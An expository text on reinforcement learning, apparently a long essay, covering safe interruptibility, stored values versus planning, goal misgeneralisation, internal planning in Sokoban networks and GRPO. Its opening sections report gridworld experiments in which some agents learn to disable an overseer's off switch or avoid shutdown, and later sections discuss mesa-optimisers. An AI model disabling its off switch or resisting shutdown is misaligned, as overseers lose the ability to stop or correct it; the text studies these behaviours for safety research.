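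"AI Safety Gridworlds" reports results for two agents, each trained for a million steps. Rainbow, an extended form of DQN, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts for Q-learning. A2C, an actor-critic method, learned to press the button. Its critic learns the value of what happens under the current policy, including interruptions. In the corridor, such a critic would value the direct route at 4.05, and the actor would shift towards the detour.

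Langlois and Everitt later ran all four of their methods on a slightly altered version of this grid, using tables of values for Q-learning and the two forms of Sarsa. They report 15 training runs per method, though an appendix gives ten. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. The probability that virtual Sarsa would disable the switch rose again near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to a fixed learning rate, which made individual runs fluctuate between strategies.

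A second grid from Leike and colleagues shows how an agent can do worse by ignoring modified actions. A flask of whisky stands between the agent and a pile of gold. Drinking the whisky brings a small reward, but afterwards the agent acts at random 90 per cent of the time and has trouble reaching the gold. In Langlois and Everitt's smaller version, the results reversed. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies walked around it. Q-learning values the square after the whisky as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold, so it counts the reward for drinking but not the later difficulty.

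Q-learning's behaviour in the off-switch grid therefore doesn't show that the agent defers to the overseer. The agent leaves the switch alone because its learning rule doesn't account for interruption, and for the same reason it can't protect itself from damage.

Policy-gradient methods, which developers also use to train many language models, are harder to classify this way. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods are easy to make safely interruptible, and A2C, which belongs to this family, pressed the button. In Langlois and Everitt's three-action test, REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, split its choices almost evenly between the first two actions and earned −0.54, less than any other method. Langlois and Everitt note that it behaves differently from all the methods they analysed and leave an exact account to future work.

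### When stopping is part of the environment

Q-learning's indifference depends on how the stop is recorded in the agent's experience. Suppose the overseer of the corridor no longer replaces the second action, but walking on leads to a shutdown state with no reward half the time. Walking on now has a value of 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5, so the first step has a value of 4.05. Disabling the switch has a higher value, 6.56, so Q-learning disables it.

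An observer might not be able to tell this case from the original one, because in both the agent halts in the corridor in half of the episodes and collects the same rewards. But the agent records the halt as "stop" in one case and as "walk on" in the other. When it records "walk on", the lost reward lowers the stored value of walking on, and there is no unaffected entry for the maximum to select.

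Leike and colleagues encountered this when they built their test. To get their result for Rainbow, they had to change the program slightly so that it updated the value of the action the mechanism imposed instead of the one the agent had proposed. Without such a change, a Q-learning agent in the corridor would learn the same value, 4.05, as it would with a shutdown state.

Multi-step targets, a common improvement to Q-learning, can also undo the protection. Rainbow normally uses these targets, which add the rewards from several actual steps to a stored value for the state reached after them. In the corridor, a three-step target for the first action would be 0 whenever the overseer stepped in, because the episode would end before the target could include any stored value. The average target would again be 4.05. Leike and colleagues switched this feature off because it makes the agent partly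 on-policy. They report that with three-step targets, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

In Orseau and Armstrong's motivating example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry in more valuable ones from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors. If the robot learns from these interruptions as part of its task, going outside loses much of its value and the robot stays in to sort boxes. Their framework avoids this by having the interruption change the robot's behaviour instead of its surroundings.

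The survival theorems concern the other case, so a Q-learning agent with accurate values would learn to avoid shutdown wherever avoiding it is optimal according to the theorems. Designers would have to change what the agent learns from to make it indifferent to a shutdown state.

Designers can also use the distinction deliberately. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would behave well in both grids if designers recorded the overseer's interruptions as replaced actions and the whisky's effects as part of the environment. This requires that changes to an action depend only on the state and what the agent would choose there, and that the designers know in advance which changes the agent should ignore.

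In an informal test, Möhn had agents balance a pole on a cart and ended the episode whenever the cart moved too far to the right. Both Q-learning and a form of Sarsa kept the cart further left on average than they did without interruptions. The theory would predict this for Q-learning, since ending the episode changes the environment. But the results varied a lot between runs, and Möhn drew no firm conclusion.

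In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) trained an agent with a table of Q-values on a grid where one square gave 10 points per step and every other square subtracted 1. A simulated person walked around and sometimes pressed a button, which moved the agent away from the rewarding square. Over 10,000 trials, the agent learned to go to the button first, disable it, and then return to the rewarding square. This earned 9,945 points per trial, close to the 9,967 available without interruptions.

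At least two explanations would reconcile this result with the proof for Q-learning, which it seems to contradict. The updates may have treated the forced moves as results of the agent's own choices. Or, since the button took effect every time, the agent may never have been able to carry out its preferred action while somebody was pressing the button, which would violate the exploration condition.

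Riedl and Harrison's remedy does not change the learning rule. Pressing the button connects the agent to a simulation in which it stays on the rewarding square and keeps collecting points, while a person moves its real body elsewhere. The agent returns to the real world only after a copy of it that does not learn has walked the body back. When they left out the copy's walk back, moved the button and removed the penalty for other squares, the agent learned to disable the button every time. Having to walk back without reward was enough to lower the value the agent stored for the button being pressed.

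In another experiment, the interruptions began only after training had finished. The agent then lost more than 40% of its reward, but it never touched the button, because it had stored no value for disabling it.

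## How stored values behave when circumstances change

Stored values that were correct during training can become wrong when the environment changes, and they stay wrong until new backups correct them. An agent may keep pursuing a means that no longer leads to reward, or overlook one that has become useful, as Riedl and Harrison's agent overlooked its button.

### A door that stops paying

In the earlier example, an agent could leave by an exit for a reward of 2 or take a key to a door that paid 10. After full training, it stores 8.1 for taking the key, 9 for walking to the door and 10 for opening it. Suppose that the door now pays nothing. Once somebody corrects a planner's model, the planner predicts no reward behind the door and takes the exit at once. The Q-learning agent has no model to correct. It has to open the door for itself and carry the loss back through its stored values, one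 step per trip. With the same settings as before (α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9), the values fall like this:

| Trips since the change | Q(take key) | Q(walk to door) | Q(open door) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 6.75 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 7.09 | 4.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5.57 | 2.81 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 2.78 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 1.84 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

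The key's value doesn't change on the first two trips and drops below 2 only after the seventh, so the agent passes up the exit's reward seven times. A smaller learning rate helps when rewards are noisy, but it slows this correction. With α at 0.1, the agent takes the key 39 times instead of seven. Doing the backups in reverse order at the end of each episode reduces the seven trips to five. If learning is switched off after training, the agent never stops taking the key.

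Training the agent separately at the door doesn't update the stored values of its earlier actions. If a trainer repeatedly places the agent at the door with the key until the stored value of opening the door is close to 0, the two earlier actions still have values of 9 and 8.1. When the agent returns to the start, it takes the key five more times.

The opposite change is harder for the agent to detect. Suppose the door starts giving a reward of 10 again after those seven trips, when the agent has switched to the exit. The agent now reaches the door only through random exploration. Its first trip back lowers the key's value further, to 1.17, because the value of walking to the door is still low. The key's value rises back above 2 only after four such trips, which again takes about 80 episodes on average at the earlier exploration rate of one episode in ten.

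A new tool can cause the same problem. Suppose a keycard appears beside the key and opens the door from a distance, so that the agent collects the reward of 10 on its next action. Taking the card is worth 9, more than the key's 8.1, and a planner with an up-to-date model takes it immediately. If the table starts the card at 0, an agent that doesn't explore never uses it. An agent that explores has to try the card seven times before the card's stored value passes the key's, which takes about 210 episodes with three options at the start and one random episode in ten.

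A neural network might assign a high value to the card from the start because it resembles a key, but it could do the same for a decorative key that opens nothing.

### Rats and unwanted food

Psychologists test animals for the same kind of error with *outcome devaluation*. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine, where they find a pellet. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, either by feeding it to the rats before the test or by pairing it with illness. In the test, the rats can press the lever again but get no food, so they can't learn that pressing now leads to something they don't want. Rats that foresee the pellet should press less than rats whose food is still attractive, while rats that rely on a stored value should press just as much, like the agent that learned about the empty door separately.

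Whether rats adjust their behavior when a food loses its appeal depends on their training. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) review the evidence and offer an explanation in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. Moderately trained rats press a lever for the food less after the change, while extensively trained rats keep pressing. But rats that have learned two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to the change even after extensive training. Rats also seem to remain sensitive when entering the food magazine, the last action before they get the food. The evidence for this is weaker, because the effect in the experiment Daw and colleagues present was significant only when the results of several groups were combined.

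Damage to specific brain regions can leave rats with only one of the two patterns. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn the task fairly normally but remain sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation. Apparently, each system can control behavior when the other is damaged.

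Daw and colleagues identify the striatal system with temporal-difference learning and the prefrontal system with a search through predicted consequences. They propose that the brain uses whichever system is more certain of its estimate. In their model, the more certain system is the one whose probability distribution over an action's possible values has the smaller variance.

This explains why the amount of training matters. A new experience immediately affects every estimate the search system makes, but it has to spread backwards through the stored values by backups. The search system is therefore more certain early on. But searching takes a lot of computation, so a brain has to take shortcuts such as ignoring some branches. In the model, the resulting inaccuracy is represented as noise that builds up with each step of the search. Looking up a stored value adds no such noise, so with enough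 training the stored value of pressing the lever becomes the more certain estimate.

Entering the magazine is one step closer to the food, so the search is shorter and its estimates remain more certain than the stored values. In the task with two actions and two foods, each action gets a smaller share of the rat's experience. The model also assumes that the world can change, so it gradually discounts old experience, and the stored values never become as certain as the search. Simulations reproduced all of these results, although Daw and colleagues aimed to match the overall pattern, not the exact response rates.

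On this account, the rat keeps pressing the lever because it relies on stored values, which is a reasonable policy. Stored values take little computation to use and are usually accurate in a familiar, simple task, but they fail when an experimenter changes the outcome without letting the rat experience the whole sequence again.

### Whether habits contain values

Persistence alone does not show that an animal has stored a value. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) models habits as the result of directly strengthening recent actions, without estimating what those actions will bring. On this view, a rat keeps pressing a lever because it has pressed it so often before.

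A simple version of such a rule would give each action a strength that rises when the agent takes that action and falls when the agent takes another. After taking the key hundreds of times, an agent with this rule would have a strong habit of taking it. Each further trip would strengthen the habit, even if the agent found nothing behind the door. Some other process, such as planning, would have to make the agent use the exit often enough to form a new habit.

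The two accounts therefore differ on what it takes to break a habit. Shenhav explains in the Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) that if habits depend on values, relearning the value of the outcome should be enough to change them, but otherwise people have to relearn the behaviour itself.

Evidence from people is hard to interpret because researchers have trouble inducing habits in the laboratory. Many instead use tasks like the one with spaceships and aliens, and count model-free choices as habitual. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that model-free learning depends entirely on reward, and so fails to capture how habits persist regardless of outcomes. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that both early and recent theories of habit emphasise repetition, whether or not reward followed. *Cognitive computational model reveals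 repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes a tendency to repeat earlier actions. This tendency doesn't directly depend on past rewards, and it weakens goal-directed control as the repetitions add up.

Model-free learning and classic habit theory both predict that well-trained animals will keep responding after a reward is devalued, so devaluation experiments cannot easily settle the dispute between them. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* notes that, in both accounts, people respond based on past rewards instead of current goals.

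Daw and colleagues mention a more telling result, that animals will learn a new response to obtain a stimulus that used to accompany food, such as a light or a tone, even after the food has been devalued. They take this to suggest that the animal stored a value for the stimulus itself. Repetition does not explain the result well, since the animal had never made the new response before. Animals therefore probably do store values for means, but a well-practised action that persists may not depend on a stored value.

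We can tell that a program with a table of Q-values stores values, because its designers know what the numbers are and how the program uses them. It is less obvious whether the actor in an actor-critic method does. Unlike Miller's habits, the actor learns from rewards, but once trained it can choose actions without storing any values.

### Adjusting to new rewards but not to new routes

Some agents fall between planning and looking up values. The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, separates where a policy leads from how rewarding those places are. For every pair of states, the agent learns

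M(s, x) = the expected discounted number of visits to x, starting from s and following the current policy

It also learns the reward R(x) for being in each state. It then calculates values when it needs them:

V(s) = Σ M(s, x) R(x)

where the sum runs over all states x. The agent learns M by temporal-difference backups of a familiar form:

M(s, x) ← M(s, x) + α[1(s = x) + γM(s′, x) − M(s, x)]

The term 1(s = x) is 1 if s and x are the same state and 0 otherwise. In effect, the agent learns a value function for every state x, as though visiting x were the only source of reward.

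In the key example, the same quantities can describe actions and their outcomes. Opening the door comes two steps after taking the key, so its discounted count is 0.9², or 0.81. The exit gives its reward immediately, so its count is 1. Multiplying these counts by the rewards gives the usual values, 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 for the key and 1 × 2 = 2 for the exit. When the agent learns that the door's reward is now 0, the key's value becomes 0.81 × 0 = 0, and the agent takes the exit without further trips.

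But if somebody changes the lock while the reward behind the door stays at 10, the count of 0.81 becomes wrong, and only new backups can correct it. It falls at the same rate as the Q-values in the table above, so the agent takes the key seven more times.

| Change | Planner with a corrected model | Successor representation | Stored Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door stops paying | Takes the exit at once | Takes the exit once it knows the new reward | Takes the key seven more times |
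| The key stops opening the door | Takes the exit at once | Takes the key seven more times | Takes the key seven more times |
| A better keycard appears | Takes the card at once | Ignores the card until it has tried it | Ignores the card until it has tried it |

The successor representation can also miss the best use of a familiar means, because its counts depend on the old policy. Suppose an agent holding the key could also open a storeroom, but the storeroom's reward was only 1 during training, so the agent always went to the door. Its count for reaching the storeroom after taking the key is therefore 0. If the storeroom's reward rises to 20 and the door's falls to 0, the agent gives the key a value of 0 and leaves by the exit. A planner would choose again under the new rewards, so it would value the key for the option of opening the storeroom.

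Daw and colleagues also discuss another compromise, which is to search a few steps ahead and use stored values from there. An agent that searched as far as the door and then looked up the value of opening it would take the key only three more times after the door stopped yielding a reward. Its stored value for opening the door would fall from 10 to 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and the search would discount each of these directly instead of waiting for backups. Game-playing programs that combine search with learned values should adapt faster for the same reason, if the change is within reach of the search.

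### Collecting keys and shields that have no use

Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning can also keep pursuing a means after it stops serving its original end. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation* when the agent remains competent in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one rewarded in training.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect keys and open chests in computer-generated mazes. Opening a chest gave a reward and used up a key, but collecting keys gave no reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys had no use.

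The agent detoured to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed the reward without increasing it. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in the top corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests.

The agent could not have learned from the training mazes when it had enough keys, because every additional key there had a use. In a maze with five keys and ten chests, for example, an agent that has opened four chests can hold at most one key, and six chests remain. Valuing every key therefore fitted the agent's experience as well as valuing a key only if there was a chest for it to open. Langosco and colleagues add that key-collecting may have been easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it received rewards.

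In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect when they changed the episode length. Their agent moved around a 14-by-14 grid that initially held five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple gave a reward of 1, and a collision with a monster gave a reward of −1 unless the agent had a shield, in which case the collision destroyed both the monster and the shield. Picking up a shield gave no reward.

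Researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200. They ran the training ten times for each group, dropped the best and worst runs, and tested the other eight on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so shields stayed useful throughout the short episodes. After that, trained agents had often destroyed all the monsters and no longer needed shields. The agents trained on short episodes kept gathering shields anyway, and collected fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, these agents picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random.

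The agents trained on short episodes behaved in a way that fell between the intended behaviour and always valuing shields above apples. This complicates proposals to limit an agent's instrumental values by using short episodes, because here the short episodes kept the agents from learning when a means stops being useful.

Both experiments tested agents that had finished learning. In another of Shah's experiments, the agent never stopped learning but still made a serious mistake. It earned a reward of 1 for each tree it cut down on a grid with room for ten trees. New trees appeared more often when more trees were standing. The chance of a new tree at each step was about 26 per cent with seven trees left, about 9 per cent with one, and one in a million with none.

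At first the agent cut trees so rarely that faster cutting always brought more reward. As it improved, it usually cut down every tree and then received almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. Standing trees lead to later reward, but the agent had no experience of their value until they became scarce. When the researchers set the chance of regrowth from an empty grid to zero, the agent never recovered.

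### When the critic and the actor disagree

These experiments measured the agents' behavior, which doesn't directly reveal the values they had stored. Langosco and colleagues examined both in the game CoinRun. In their training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. Trained agents run past the coin when it is somewhere else.

In a first comparison of 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin, the critic's values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The coin made no discernible difference. The critic had apparently learned to value the end wall, or something close to it.

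They then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been seeking the state with the highest critic value, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, even though the critic's value was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right, which used to end at the place the critic had learned to value.

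The training levels did not distinguish between these. Reaching the coin ended the episode, so the agent never saw what lay beyond the wall. Until then, each step right brought it closer to the highest-valued states, which would have taught the actor to keep moving right.

Once learning stops, the critic no longer influences the actor. If learning had continued, the drop in value beyond the wall would have produced a negative TD error and made moving right less likely there. Without that correction, the two networks can generalise differently for as long as the agent is in use. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function.

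The critic's values alone don't show whether a trained actor-critic agent pursues some means, such as resources or access, because the actor may ignore something the critic values or keep pursuing something the critic rates poorly. An agent that chooses directly by its Q-values doesn't have this problem, because those values determine its actions.

The same uncertainty applies to the surplus keys. The agent in that experiment also had an actor and a critic, but Langosco and colleagues measured the critic only in CoinRun. The critic may have overvalued the surplus keys, or the actor may have learned to go to any key it saw.

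### More varied training

One remedy is to include the missing situations in training. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near one corner, Langosco's agent kept relying on the corner until the cheese's position varied over a fairly large area.

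A few unusual levels in training may not be enough to change an agent's behaviour, because they have little effect on its average reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 in every ordinary level and 0 in every level where a means is no longer useful. If only 1 per cent of the training levels are of the second kind, the agent averages 0.99 and has little to gain by changing, but it would earn nothing in a new setting where all levels are of that kind.

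*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent pursuing the wrong goal can pass training if training only requires an average return within some tolerance of the best possible, and the unusual levels make up a smaller share of training than that tolerance.

Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent has the most *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the return it gets. In the example, regret is 0 in ordinary levels and 1 in the unusual ones, so an adversary that picks levels for their regret would choose only the unusual ones until the agent improved. They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a given tolerance of the smallest possible, its return on any mix of the available levels is within that same tolerance of the best return. This guarantee weakens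 if the agent cannot fully observe which level it is in, because some regret is then unavoidable.

The test used a new version of keys and chests, in which ordinary levels had three keys and ten chests and unusual ones had ten keys and three chests. When training levels were drawn at random from a fixed mix, the agent overvalued keys unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels were unusual. Methods that selected levels for high regret could often succeed with far fewer unusual levels. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, for instance, all of these methods worked when 1 per cent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere, whereas random selection again needed about 10 per cent.

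The results depended on how well the program could estimate regret. The best possible return is often unknown in practice, so the researchers also tested using the highest return the agent had achieved on a level instead. This worked badly in keys and chests because an agent rarely does well by chance in a maze with few chests. Its best past result was too low, so the program underestimated its regret. With these estimates, one of the more advanced methods did worse than random selection. When the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly, the same method worked even when only one in 100,000 levels was unusual.

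The approach also needs a way to produce the relevant levels and a correct reward in each. When the mix contained no unusual levels, the method could succeed only if the program could create them by editing others. Designers therefore still have to allow for the kind of change that might occur, even if they don't know which cases will cause trouble.

More varied training doesn't remove instrumental value, because it teaches the agent to collect keys whenever they help as well as to stop when it has enough. If resources or access are useful in many of the added levels, an agent with more accurate value estimates would pursue them more reliably.

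### Whether stored values keep an agent close to its training

Some researchers see an advantage in an agent that adapts poorly. The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge argues that amortised optimisers, which do most of their computation in training, stay closer to the behaviour they learned there than direct optimisers, such as planners, do. A planner can choose any plan its search reaches, even one unlike anything it has done before, and more computing time lets it search further. An agent that looks up stored values gets the same answer however much time it has. If it never learned to gather resources or avoid an overseer, it has no obvious way to work out how.

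The keycard example supports this argument. The planner used the card immediately, while the agent with a table needed about 210 episodes and wouldn't have learned to use it at all without exploration. Riedl and Harrison's agent never used the button that would have stopped the interruptions. Both agents missed an effective means because they had no stored value for it.

The argument applies less to means that an agent already values. The agent in keys and chests erred by staying close to its training and collecting every key. Familiar actions can have different consequences in a new setting, and a planner with an accurate model of that setting would stop collecting keys sooner.

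Learned behaviour can even be worse than random behaviour. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it could learn by following an expert. When a bot that always went in a wrong order replaced the expert, the agent followed the bot and collected penalty after penalty, although its inputs included its rewards. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent did more than look up fixed values, since it picked up the order during each episode by watching its partner, but it kept to the strategy it had learned in training.

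An agent that learned a harmful means in training would likewise keep using it. In the corridor with the off switch, Empirical Sarsa stored 4.05 for the direct route and 6.56 for the detour that disabled the switch. If the overseer then stops interrupting, the direct route becomes worth 8.1, and a planner with a corrected model would take it. The agent with stored values will keep disabling the switch unless it tries the direct route again and learns from the result.

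Millidge's argument is therefore more convincing about whether an agent will discover a new means than about whether it will give up an old one. Millidge also assumes that the trained system only looks up its answers, but a large neural network may have learned to search internally.

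## Whether policies trained without a model search internally

Model-free training does not prevent a network from learning to search, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out whether it searches. They have done this most thoroughly for agents that play Sokoban.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Programs can generate new levels without limit, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising them.

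### Playing better with more time

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used an actor-critic method to train networks on about 900,000 Sokoban levels. Their main design, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Most later work examines a version that has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Its memory carries over from one move to the next. The researchers gave the network neither the rules of the game nor a procedure for simulating moves.

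After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 per cent of levels it had not been trained on. A network with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves solved 84 per cent. The DRC was trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven.

The DRC also did well in Boxworld, a game in which coloured keys open boxes of the same colour, each key works only once, and opening the wrong box can put the goal out of reach. A key's value depends on the layout of the level, so storing one value per colour would not be enough. After 200 million steps, the DRC solved about 80 per cent of levels, compared with about 50 per cent for the best conventional network.

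Guez and colleagues forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the network processed the same board repeatedly before moving. The DRC then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler network, which also had a memory but not one laid out like the board, did not improve. Since waiting does not change a stored value, the improvement suggests that the DRC used the extra steps for further computation.

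*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a similar gain of 4.7 per cent from six extra steps, and a slight decline beyond 16. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. Without it, the agent sometimes pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the level.

### Finding plans inside the network

A network could play better with more time for reasons other than planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for plans in the network's memory. They define planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence the agent's actions. They tested whether a DRC does each of these.

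They began with *linear probes*, classifiers that predict something from a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also answer "never". Each probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer stored for the square, but predicted far better than a similar probe given the board itself. Adding the numbers for the neighbouring squares made little difference, so the network seems to store its future moves square by square.

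A successful probe doesn't show that an agent plans, since the CoinRun agent that always ran right also had a predictable future. But Bush and colleagues saw the DRC's predicted routes change before it acted. In some levels, a longer route replaced an obvious one that turned out to be blocked. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at a time. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate.

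To test whether these routes affected behaviour, the researchers edited them. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. They then changed the numbers in its memory so that the short route read as "never" and the long route's first square pointed along that route. An edit succeeded if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. As a comparison, they made edits of a similar size using untrained probes:

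| Edited route | Layer | Trained probe | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's path | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's path | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results are strong for the agent's path but weaker for the box's path, especially in the first layer, and success rates varied widely among the untrained probes. Still, a few edits to the memory made the agent follow a different route through to the end of the level, not just change its next move.

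Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose memory held more accurate routes benefited more from extra time, which links the behaviour Guez found to the internal plans. The researchers also found evidence of planning in a network without the DRC's repeated processing and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but whether ordinary networks learn to plan in ordinary environments remains an open question.

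### How the network builds a plan

Probes can show that a plan exists, but not how the network produces it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of this procedure from the weights of another DRC. Its three layers contain 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers covering the board. The researchers identified 59 of these as path channels, most of which represent a direction of movement. For example, a high number on a square of a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

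Repeatedly erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent.

The network builds a route roughly as follows:

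1. It places high numbers on squares next to boxes and targets.
2. Its weights copy each high number one square further in the direction of travel, or round a corner if the way ahead is blocked. The route grows from both ends.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase the steps that led there. Another route can then take over.
4. If two routes for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

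The second step contains part of a model of the game, because the weights encode how each move changes a position. The training method never estimated such a model. The network learned it because predicting where a push leads helped it earn reward.

This procedure resembles the backups of temporal-difference learning, which also carry value backwards from a reward to the means of reaching it. But those backups happen over many training episodes, whereas the network extends its routes while deciding what to do. If such a network played the hallway game, it could trace a route back from the door to the key the first time it saw the hallway. The key would matter as a step on that route, so the network would need no stored value for it.

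Taufeeque and colleagues think the network's critic also uses the plan, estimating the value of a position by counting the squares on the planned routes. If they are right, what researchers call a learned value could be the result of a search.

However, the network's weights still store an attraction to targets that applies in every level. If a new wall blocked a route, the agent could find another, and Bush and colleagues show examples of plans changing when walls appear and disappear. But if targets stopped giving a reward, nothing in the procedure would adjust for this, and the agent would presumably go on pushing boxes until further training changed its weights. The successor representation, by contrast, adapts at once to new rewards but not to new routes.

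The network is also limited to the kinds of object it trained with. It can find new routes in new levels, which a lookup table could not do, but those routes are made up of the kinds of pushes that occurred in training.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues goals of its own by internal reasoning. They cite its internal planning and a difference between what it values and what it was rewarded for. Each step in training carried a small penalty, but the path channels do not represent it. The network selects short routes only because a short route usually connects a box to a target first. Their case that the network searches is strong, and they found the same main components in four other separately trained networks. The claim about goals is weaker, because the "goal" amounts to a fixed habit of building routes towards targets.

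### Telling search from a rich stored response

A sceptic could reply that the network only applies stored rules for extending routes. That is true, but a chess program also applies stored rules when it searches. What matters is whether the agent works out the consequences of several options for the situation in front of it or goes straight to a response that training attached to similar situations. The two predict different results in tests:

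| Test | Stored response | Search |
|---|---|---|
| More time before acting | Same choice | Better choices on hard problems |
| Options represented inside | The action it will take | Also options that it later rejects |
| Editing a distant step of the plan | Little effect on the current choice | Earlier choices change to fit |
| Moving a wall in view of the agent | Old response, unless training covered similar cases | A new route without further training |

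None of these tests is decisive alone. Extra time could help a network that doesn't search if it needs a few steps to process the board. A network with varied training might respond well to a moved wall because it has stored many responses. The evidence that the DRC searches is convincing because the behavioural tests, the edits and the analysis of its weights all support it. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist of similar signs, such as predicting several moves ahead, refining gradually and revising routes that turn out to be blocked.

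An agent can also do some of both. The DRC has only nine layers of processing before each move, so it cannot work out a long route in a single move. It relies on its memory to keep partial plans and continue them on later moves.

### Training language models without a critic

Researchers have not mapped any large language model in this much detail. They do know how developers train these models, and one common method involves no value function at all. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model produces several answers to the same question, and the trainer compares each answer's reward with those of the others. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning in language models, gives the formula:

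A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group of answers. A_i is the answer's *advantage*, which is positive if the answer scores above the group's mean and negative if it scores below (*OR Else*, 2026). Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

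Suppose a model gives eight answers to a maths problem and two are correct. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58.

GRPO applies the same advantage to every *token*, or piece of text, in an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, contrasts this with ordinary value functions, which discount rewards. Suppose both correct answers check the result by substituting it back into the equation, and one of the six wrong answers does too. The advantages of these three answers add up to about 2.9, so training makes checking more likely. Checking brings no reward of its own and nothing in the program estimates its value, so its usefulness is retained only as a tendency to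 check.

The same method would teach an agent to take the key. Suppose two of four trips go through the key and earn 10, while the other two use the exit and earn 2. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 4, so the advantages are +1 for the key trips and −1 for the exit trips. Taking the key, walking to the door and opening it all become more likely after this one group. Under TD(0), the key's value did not change until the third trip.

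This stored tendency carries less information than a Q-value. If the door gave a reward of 3 instead of 10, the advantages would still be +1 and −1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. Once every trip in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are 0 and learning stops.

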